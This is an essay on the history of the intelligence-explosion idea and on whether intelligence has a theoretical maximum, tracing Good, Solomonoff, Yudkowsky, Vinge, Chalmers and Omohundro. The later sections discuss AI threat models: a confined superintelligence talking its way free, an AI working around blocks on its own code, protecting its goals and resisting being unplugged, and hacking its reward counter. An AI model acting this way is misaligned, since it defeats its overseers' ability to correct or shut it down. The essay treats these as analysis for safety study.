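# Intelligence explosion and the theoretical maximum of intelligence

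## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines drive a rapid rise in machine intelligence, to far above the human level. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1959 and named it in 1965. From the late 1990s, a small group of writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, took up Good's argument. Many of them added that the rise would continue until it reached some limit, and that this limit is very far above human intelligence.

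The fuller claim is that there is a maximum possible intelligence, that humans are far below it, and that self-improving machines would get close to it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) accepts that the laws of physics impose limits, thinks it unlikely that human brains come anywhere near them, and finds some reason to expect that machine intelligence "might be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible".

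It helps to take the claim apart:

1. A ceiling exists: there is a maximum of intelligence that no system can exceed.
2. The ceiling lies far above humans.
3. Self-improvement would come near the ceiling.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. In noughts and crosses, nobody can do better than perfect play, and most adults can play perfectly. If intelligence in general worked like that game, a maximum would exist and we would already be just below it. Or the maximum might be very far above us, and machines might still stop improving before they reach it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, broadly agrees with Chalmers but allows for this second possibility. He thinks today's computers are very far from the physical limits, but that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before it reaches them.

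The physical limit on how much computing a kilogram of matter can do supports the idea that intelligence has a ceiling. It is little help in judging whether people or machines could build something close to that limit, which is mostly an engineering question.

An intelligence explosion requires less than the full claim. It requires only that there is no maximum close above human intelligence and that the process doesn't stall too early. A person can therefore accept Good's argument without having a view on whether a maximum exists.

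### The terms

*Recursive self-improvement* drives an intelligence explosion. A system improves itself or designs its successor, and each improvement increases its ability to make the next one. A program that tunes its own settings without getting better at tuning does improve itself, but this doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

A *speed explosion* is a rapid rise in computing speed that occurs as faster machines design still faster ones. Ray Solomonoff published the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed it to a few lines in 1996. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Chalmers treats a speed explosion as logically independent of an intelligence explosion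 and does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so an engineer who thought the same thoughts a thousand times faster would not be more intelligent in his sense.

A *singularity*, in the strict sense, is a quantity reaching infinity in finite time. Chalmers shows how one would come about if the two explosions ran together. Let each generation of machines take two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. By the clock the generations take

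2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and after *n* generations intelligence stands at 1.1ⁿ times its starting value. Infinitely many generations fit into the four years, so intelligence passes every finite level before they are up. Neither Chalmers nor Hutter expects this to happen, because both think physics stands in the way. An intelligence explosion doesn't need it either. In fact the strict singularity and the ceiling exclude one another: if intelligence has a maximum, it cannot go to infinity. Many people use "singularity" more loosely, and Chalmers himself uses it for Good's explosion, with or without the infinity.

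A *ceiling* is the theoretical maximum of intelligence, which can be mathematical, physical or practical. A mathematical ceiling is the best score that any agent, running on anything, could get under some exact definition of intelligence. A physical ceiling is the best that the laws of nature allow with real matter and energy. A practical ceiling is the best that anyone could build with the time, materials and know-how available, and it may be much lower.

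A *plateau* is a level at which self-improvement stops although higher levels are possible. For example, someone who types with two fingers gets faster for a few months and then stays at about forty words a minute, even with more practice of the same kind. That speed is a plateau, because people who learn to use all ten fingers type much faster. There is also a higher ceiling that no method of practice can raise, because human fingers can only move so fast. The two-finger typist can't tell from the stalled speed alone whether it is a plateau or the ceiling. Similarly, if machines stopped improving themselves, that alone would not show that they had reached the maximum possible intelligence.

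### Good's argument

Good had earlier ideas to build on. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes two that are close to his. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines that build machines have a critical level of complexity. Below it, each machine can only make something simpler than itself. Above it, each can make something more complex and more capable, and the process can become "explosive". In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass us soon after they got started. That same year, in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) guessed that a machine would probably go from our intellectual inferior to our superior if it "could do its own programming".

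The argument proper first appears in Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which began as a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Most of the paper concerns neurons and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network, and the explosion takes up one paragraph near the end. In Good's scenario, somebody designs a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and people then use it to design a better one. At that point, Good wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur, and people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

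Good also gave a reason to expect the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little real use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. This argument concerns only the start of the rise in machine intelligence and gives no information about any upper limit.

Good (1965) gave the famous, tighter version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be far better at it than any human. It could therefore design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence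 explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good defines the machine as far more intelligent than any human before it has designed anything, so his definition already includes part of his conclusion that we would be left far behind. The definition also compares the machine only with people. If people built the first machine, that comparison is enough for one round of redesign, because a better designer than they are should be able to improve on their work. It does not settle whether the tenth machine can improve on itself as readily as the first could. Good simply wrote "unquestionably" at this step, and Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with explicit premises to cover it.

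Good discussed how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine. Lord Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor bargain, but replied that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a guess, and it assumes that intelligence just above the human level is not much harder to achieve than human-level intelligence. Good also thought that scale could make up for careless design. He suggested that it might be possible to educate a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components to ultraintelligence, or a carelessly designed one with 10¹³.

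One objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment. Definitions of recursive self-improvement therefore cover both a machine that builds its successor and one that rebuilds itself.

Good's predictions of when the first machine would be built were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, lists them: about twenty years from 1959, give or take a factor of one and a half; then 1978; then more likely than not before the end of the century; then, in 1970, around 1994. The misses are evidence that Good underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but they don't affect the reasoning about what it would do.

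### What Good wrote about limits

The 1965 paper is more than fifty pages long and is mostly about how brains store and recall meaning. Good never puts an upper limit on the intelligence of machines in it, and two passages come closest to doing so.

One is about attention span. Good supposed that a single thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons active together for about half a second, and that intelligence requires a short-term memory about twenty assemblies long, or about ten seconds. A machine might do somewhat better. Good thought there would still be a longest useful span "for a given cost in equipment", so spending more on equipment would raise the limit.

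The other passage does contain the words "upper limit", and it concerns the brain. Good asked how many assemblies could be linked by neurons they all share. If each assembly takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex (Good admitted this was largely a guess), then *q* previously unconnected assemblies have at most about (1/30)^*q* of the cortex in common. With five billion neurons, the shared group shrinks to less than one neuron once *q* passes log₃₀(5 × 10⁹), which is about six and a half. Good did not think this much of a handicap, since such high-order associations rarely matter. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so doubling it would require squaring that number. This may suggest diminishing returns, but Good did not draw that conclusion, and it would be a stretch to read the passage as a theory of maximum intelligence.

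As for the machines that come after the first, Good declined to speculate: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The word "ceiling" appears three years earlier, with nearly the opposite meaning, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good considered the possibility of a ceiling below the level of gifted people, where machines would be useful but uninspired, even if they could translate quickly and write music and poetry. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He regarded it as "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note, he explains that "explosive" means far faster than anything yet seen in any science, which is still a finite pace.

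In another note in the essay, Good suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. If it were true, it might also hold for artificial brains, and the ceiling on intelligence could be not far above us. But Good preferred other explanations. The head may be about as large as it can be without making us top-heavy, the body about as tall as the bones will bear, and the neuron about as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals. The limits on head size and height don't apply to a machine in a building, though noise might affect any device made of very small parts. This is an early and sketchy form of an argument that later writers relied on heavily, that whatever stopped human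 intelligence at its current level need not stop machines there.

One of the volume's editors added a note after Good's text, cautioning that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, but the same concern would apply if the intractable problem were designing a better mind.

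Later writers could get from Good an argument for an intelligence explosion and a reason to doubt that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, but not the idea that the explosion ends near a maximum.

### The early AI-safety writers

The people who supplied that idea worked mostly outside universities. Chalmers notes that academics largely ignored Good's article when it came out, and that later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. One forum was the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, hundreds of discussions there produced ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public. The list's early archives are private, so it is often hard to tell who thought of what first.

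Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that its purpose shifted from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. By 2012, Hutter reports, the annual Singularity Summits were drawing nearly a thousand participants. Some people still derided the idea of a singularity, and *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a survey of the subject on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, began by asking why.

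The early period runs roughly from 1996, when Yudkowsky put his essay "Staring at the Singularity" online, to 2014, when Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

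## How the explosion came to be described as a climb to a limit

Good's intelligence explosion has no endpoint. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky later tried to calculate where such a process would lead and got infinity. The idea of a limit arose largely as a correction to that result.

### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed seven milestones in AI. The first was the Dartmouth summer study group of 1956, where modern AI research began, and the last was a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. The third was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, which nobody had built yet. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which did well in several other areas, could not find good rules of thumb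 for its own use.

Solomonoff's calculation concerns the last step, and it uses three quantities:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and equals 1 at the start.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and also equals 1 at the start.
- *R* is the rate of spending on AI machines. If *R* = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community.

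The community grows by whatever the money buys:

dc/dt = Rx

The second equation makes the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers working on it:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that a community of the original size would double *x* every four years, which was roughly the trend at the time. This gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

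To combine the two, multiply the second equation by *Rx*. The left side becomes R·dx/dt, and the right side becomes Ac·dc/dt, because *Rx* is the same thing as dc/dt. Integrating from the start gives R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2, and therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

In ordinary exponential growth, a community twice as large grows twice as fast, and its size never reaches infinity. Because of the *c*² here, once *c* is large, a community twice as large grows about four times as fast, and *c* reaches infinity on a definite date for any positive *R*, however small.

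Solomonoff gave the time to infinity for three rates of spending. His figures are slightly too high, as direct integration of the equation shows:

| *R* | Solomonoff's figure | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The errors are only about a tenth of a year and don't affect the argument. Spending matters strikingly little. With a hundredth of the money, the wait is less than five times as long.

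Solomonoff also used the model to estimate when the "infinity point" would come. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, about enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make *R* equal to 0.1, and the infinity point would come eleven years later, in about 2036.

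Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that when infinities like this occur in science, they usually mean that the equations stop being valid somewhere on the way. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. So far this had taken a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for several more orders of magnitude, but admitted that beyond those he had only faith, based on past performance. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those eleven years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year.

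Solomonoff didn't work out what happens if computing stops getting cheaper, but it is easy to add this to the model. Let *x* rise as before until it reaches some maximum, and then stay there. From that point on, dc/dt equals *R* times the maximum, which is a constant. The community then grows by the same amount every year, and the infinity disappears. With *R* = 0.1, the equations give these times:

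| Most that computing per dollar can improve | Improvement stops after | Community is 100 times its original size after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.6 years | 104 years |
| 100 times | 9.9 years | 18.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.7 years | 11.3 years |
| no limit | never | 10.9 years |

Any limit prevents growth from reaching infinity, but whether the growth still resembles an explosion depends on how high the limit is. A limit of 1,000 delays Solomonoff's hundredfold growth by about five months, while a limit of 10 delays it by more than ninety years.

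In every row with a limit, computing reaches that limit. This is no evidence that real machines would do the same, because the result depends on an assumption of the model, that later improvements are no harder than earlier ones. The limit applies only to computing power per dollar, so the community can grow forever as long as somebody keeps buying machines.

*c* measures the size of a workforce, and having a hundred times as many researchers is different from having one who is a hundred times as intelligent. Chalmers suggests calling this part of Solomonoff's argument a "population explosion". In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that one big machine would do better than many separate scientists, because scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, while the parts of a single machine can exchange everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with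 *n* times the capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive. If he was right, growth would be faster than in his equations, at least until something else limited it.

### Infinity in four years

Yudkowsky took the infinity more seriously. In November 1996 he argued on the extropians list that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, which is why "everything goes to infinity". He asked how anybody could imagine the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, reaching an intermediate level and stopping there.

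Robin Hanson, later known as an economist, replied that this depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. The difficulty might grow so fast that each further step takes longer, even though the beings taking it are smarter. Hanson claimed only that we knew far too little to rule this out.

Yudkowsky (1996) answered on 16 November with the series behind the speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer power takes less time than the last, and computer power becomes infinite four years after computers match human researchers. He added that the machines wouldn't need to be smarter, because under "Recursive Moore's Law", where regular doublings of computer power speed up the computers' own designers, computer power could grow faster than the difficulty of any task.

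This answers Hanson if speed becomes infinite, because an infinitely fast machine can finish any finite amount of work. But if physics limits speed, the machine can do only so much thinking in a year, and the difficulty of the next improvement matters again.

Hanson (1996) objected the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no good argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years of the designers' own time. The second objection matters because the series adds up to four years only if each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125, … years, which still add up to a finite total of eight years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes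 two years. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, … years, so progress slows down even though the designers keep getting faster.

Another subscriber, Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that chips would soon reach the limits of the optical process used to make them. His old home computer had started in about a second, while his newer Unix machine needed a lot of software and "ugly incantations" before he could begin work. Leitl was wrong about the timing, since computing power kept growing for decades. But he described a useful possibility, that progress could plateau between the limits of one technology and the arrival of the next.

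*Nanotechnology*, another post from that month, used doublings of eighteen months, which gives infinity in three years instead of four. It put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and then-current computers at 10¹², a gap of about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years. Adding the final three years, it predicted infinity in 2025, which did not happen. The calculation assumes that a computer with as many operations per second as a brain can already do the work of a human researcher. Chalmers thought this kind of extrapolation was a poor guide because finding the right algorithms was a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

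On 18 November Yudkowsky announced "Staring Into The Singularity", the essay through which the series became well known. He wanted it to show how incomprehensible smarter beings would be, and in it he urged people to reach the singularity as fast as possible. By 2010 the essay was labelled "obsolete", and according to Chalmers, Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. Yudkowsky later wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and in the same piece he described AI as a technology that might break "the upper bound on intelligence". He meant the human level rather than a theoretical maximum. The human level has been the upper bound for tens of thousands of years because nothing smarter has been around.

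### The limit replaces the infinity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did more than anyone to popularize the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He saw no reason why it should not then create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and he called the result an exponential runaway. He set no upper limit on this runaway. He did describe a wall that science fiction writers had already run into, a date after which their best extrapolations led to the unknowable. This wall is a limit on what people can predict, and it would exist whatever the maximum level of machine intelligence.

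Vinge considered one way progress might stop early. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people thought, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware might then level off in the early 2000s because the design work had become too complex for people to automate. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Progress would level off below human intelligence, and the explosion would never start.

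Vinge also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-level mind that runs very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which thinks better as well. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years of experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, a high physical limit on computing speed does not by itself show that intelligence can go far above ours, because somebody would also have to find out how to use the speed for better thinking.

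Chalmers explicitly replaces infinity with a limit. He first combines the speed and intelligence explosions and follows them to infinity, then points out that the accepted laws of physics rule this out, and that finite energy would prevent it even in a universe without relativity or quantum mechanics. He still suggests that both speed and intelligence would go as far as physics allows.

The reasoning takes a process that would otherwise run forever, puts a barrier in its way, and concludes that the process would run up to the barrier. This holds if nothing else can stop the process first. A car with unlimited fuel on a road that ends at the sea will reach the sea, but a real car may run out of fuel on the way. Chalmers claims only that there is "some reason" to expect the process to approach the limits. His formal argument doesn't mention them and ends with AI++, his label for AI at least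 as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The process could reach AI++ and then stop at a tiny fraction of what is possible.

The AI-safety community came to include the limit in its definition of an intelligence explosion. LessWrong is a discussion site on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its wiki entry *Intelligence explosion*, which cites work from 2012, describes a chain of agents, each better than the last at improving its successor, that continues "until some limit is reached". This limit, according to the entry, "is conjectured to be much, much higher than human intelligence".

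Those two sentences contain all three claims about the ceiling, but the entry presents only the height of the limit as a conjecture. It builds the other two, that the limit exists and that the climb goes all the way up to it, into the meaning of the term. "Some limit" is vague enough to include a plateau, but the entry later refers to physical limits. Machines reach those limits in both a "hard takeoff", in which they become superintelligent very quickly, and a "soft takeoff", and the entry distinguishes the two only by how fast this happens.

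The entry's example helps explain why this seemed natural. An AI takes over other computers through the internet, uses them to invent nanotechnology, and turns a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer, which it then uses to look for better algorithms. Until the last step, nearly all the progress comes from getting more hardware. If self-improvement works that way, it is reasonable to expect it to end when the matter runs out or the laws of physics allow no further improvement. It's less obvious how it would end if most of the progress came from better ideas.

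A later version of the entry, on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research on AI safety, opens by defining an intelligence explosion as what happens if a machine gets "fast, consistent returns" over an extended period on the work it puts into improving its own cognitive powers. The older passage about physical limits is still there further down, but the definition no longer needs it. The new definition is better because it focuses on what people disagree about, which is whether the returns stay fast and consistent, and one can study that without knowing where the maximum is.

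Some people who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion did not describe it as a climb to a limit. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) pointed out that Good's original notion concerned the beginning of the explosion more than its end.

Loosemore and Goertzel chose a modest endpoint, a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level, measured loosely by how fast it makes discoveries. At 1,000 times, if the gain were all in speed, a machine could go from high-school physics to relativity in a day. They didn't deny that the process might continue, but thought that following it further would stretch present concepts too far. They also noted that improvements in the depth of thought, as opposed to its speed, might be subject to fundamental limits that nobody yet understands. Their lower figure matches the growth factor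 that Solomonoff thought very likely, although he was measuring the capacity of a research community. A hundredfold gain seems to have been enough for anyone who wanted to show that the world would change completely, and it requires no theory of the maximum.

### Omohundro's endpoint

By contrast, Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, argued in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that self-improvement makes a system more predictable. A person who understands today's version may not understand the next one, but Omohundro argued that self-improvement pushes a system towards the same design, the ideal rational agent of economics, whether it starts out as a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolutionary algorithm.

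Such an agent has two separate parts. Its utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and its probabilities express what it believes. For each possible action it calculates the expected utility,

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome),

and it takes the action with the highest value. Afterwards it updates its beliefs according to what happened.

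John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived this way of choosing from a list of axioms in the 1940s, and others later extended it. Omohundro saw that an AI that arose in some complicated way need not obey such axioms, so he rebuilt the argument around what a system loses by breaking them. Everything a system does uses up space, time, matter or free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He called it a *vulnerability* when a system uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return.

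Omohundro's simplest example is a person who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives in circles, using up fuel and time without ever being better off. A sensible driver would notice and stop by giving up one of the three preferences, which is the kind of change Omohundro predicts.

Beliefs can be vulnerable too. Suppose someone thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and also a 60% chance of losing. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the horse wins, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it loses. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the bookmaker gains 20 cents whether the horse wins or loses. Omohundro relies on a theorem that a system with none of these kinds of vulnerability must behave like the rational agent.

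Omohundro explained why evolution leaves animals and people with many vulnerabilities. He once watched a male bird mistake its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. The bird flew at it for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection removes errors like this only if they keep happening to a species, and car bumpers are new. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for weaknesses that would show up in situations it has never met. In *AGI-08 Talk*, from March 2008, Omohundro described the rational agent as the limit of this process, provided that removing the irrationalities doesn't take too many resources. Checking a large mind for every possible inconsistency would take a great deal of computing, so a real system would probably tolerate some.

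This limit differs from a maximum of intelligence because it concerns whether a system's choices are consistent with each other, which indicates very little about how well the system does. A gambler whose beliefs about horses are perfectly consistent but completely wrong has no vulnerability in Omohundro's sense, yet will still lose money at the races. Two ideally rational agents can also differ enormously in what they know and how much they can compute, so a machine could get very close to Omohundro's endpoint while staying far below any ceiling on intelligence. AIXI, Hutter's mathematically defined ideal agent, goes further because it also has a rule for forming its beliefs.

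Omohundro argued that machines would have a motive to keep improving themselves. A better algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence and helps with almost any goal, whether the system plays chess or proves theorems. He didn't think designers could prevent this. If they blocked a system's access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build another program to do the forbidden computations.

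A motive to self-improve doesn't guarantee success, and Omohundro's own principles imply that the motive can end. He introduces his "resource balance principle" by asking how a body should divide its space between heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space, until the last bit of space does equal good in both. Omohundro applied this to memory, software and hardware. Applied to self-improvement, it means that a rational system would stop working on its own intelligence once the same resources did more for its goals elsewhere. A machine whose goal is to make paper might reach a point where another paper mill is a better investment than another year of research on itself. Omohundro doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows naturally from his principle. The machine's intelligence would then level off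 because the machine chose to stop improving it.

### What safety writers drew from a high limit

If machine intelligence could get only slightly above ours, bad goals in a machine would be a serious problem, but people could probably notice it, switch the machine off and try again. Early safety writers expected machines to become far too intelligent for that, so they concluded that the goals must be right before the climb begins.

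Vinge considered two ways of staying in control and rejected both. The first was to confine the machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years of their own time, a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The second was to build in strict rules. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, so competition would favour versions without them. He thought people would still be free to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

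Setting the initial conditions helps only if they last, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect that they would. If an agent loves books and something changes its goal to burning them, its future self will work against what it now values. The agent therefore has a strong reason to protect its utility function, for example by keeping copies in safe places. Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored form and reward a change to it. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might deter rivals by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing them the change, a case he credited to Carl Shulman. He thought the first two were unlikely to matter much.

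Ordinarily, then, a self-improving system keeps its initial goals throughout the climb. Omohundro concluded in 2007 that the choice of utility function was the critical issue, because people could still choose it. He compared this to stories about genies, in which we get what we ask for but not what we wanted. His paper of the same year, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the social context in which the first systems operate as a second means of influence, besides their design. Chalmers, too, recommended building the right values into the first AIs.

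The high limit leads to this conclusion only if goals last. In 1996 Yudkowsky believed the climb went to infinity, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In another post to the extropians list, he argued that if our lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that this knowledge may override whatever goals people had built in. He therefore expected the Powers to be ethical, and warned that built-in laws of robotics could backfire badly. He and Omohundro disagree about whether a very intelligent system would revise its basic goals, and their disagreement does not depend on where the limit is.

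Even if an AI's goals last, someone has to specify them correctly first. In Omohundro's example, a chess program whose goal is to maximise the number in its win counter has no need to play chess, because it can increase the number directly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, discusses the difficulty of specifying goals for an advanced AI. It sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day, whose only goal is to maximise reward. Such a system might take over its reward signal, and it might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. If so, the wrong kind of goal could cause a plateau.

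The safety argument requires only a machine capable enough to stop people from correcting it, not one at the theoretical maximum of intelligence. Vinge's prisoner is weakly superhuman, a mind like ours that runs faster. Omohundro's chess robot tries to prevent people from unplugging it because it can't win games while it is switched off. Once a machine can stop people from correcting it, whether the ceiling is a thousand or a billion times higher makes little difference to our ability to fix its goals. A ceiling or a lasting plateau below that level would undermine the argument, which is why it mattered so much to these writers that the limit was well above the human level.

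The speed of the climb matters at least as much. If machines took fifty years to go from our level to far above it, people would have many chances to find bad goals in machines they could still switch off, but if it took a weekend, they might have none. Speed may therefore be the most important difference between a soft takeoff and a hard one for anyone hoping to correct a mistake, though the LessWrong entry treats it as a detail by describing the two as differing "only" in speed.

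## The argument that each generation can build a better one

The early safety writers relied on Good's argument, which supported its key step only with the word "unquestionably". In 2010 Chalmers replaced that word with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

### From AI to AI++

In Chalmers's terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far above us as we are above mice. The argument has three premises:

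1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are more cautious estimates than those of most people who expected an explosion. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. Chalmers did not define it as anything that would prevent the explosion, because the conclusion would then be almost empty, amounting to the claim that the explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

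He supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. By 2012 he relied less on this second argument, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had.

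The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as that brain. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, and a small improvement on human-level AI is enough to reach AI+.

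The amplification premise contains Good's argument.

### The induction

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is by definition one that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above 0, if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
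3. If AIₙ exists for every *n*, there will be AI++.

The first step is true by definition, and so is most of the second. The exception is the claim about the world that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions exclude such a series, because every gain is at least the fixed amount δ. He is right about that, but defining the next generation as at least δ better doesn't ensure that anybody can build it. McDermott's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt step 2.

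It matters whether δ is an amount or a ratio. Suppose human intelligence is 1, the first AI+ is at 1.1, and AI++ requires 100. If each generation adds another 0.1, this takes 990 generations. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ, and the number of generations needed is

ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the 49th generation passes the mark. Chalmers suggests reading δ as a ratio and treating AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. This also deals with the objection that many small steps might never add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++.

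The induction does not establish how long each generation takes. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years, and at three months they take about twelve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that this interval, which he calls the generation time, deserves much more attention. He estimates that designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main training stage of a language model takes months, and redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds. Redesigning that software affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects its improvements to run out early unless the slower processes also continue.

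Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is rising anyway. Average IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade, and culture adds to what people can do. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would take people to the level of AI+ at best. He saw little reason to think that economic and cultural growth could produce a gap like the one between a human and a mouse in that time.

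### The proportionality thesis

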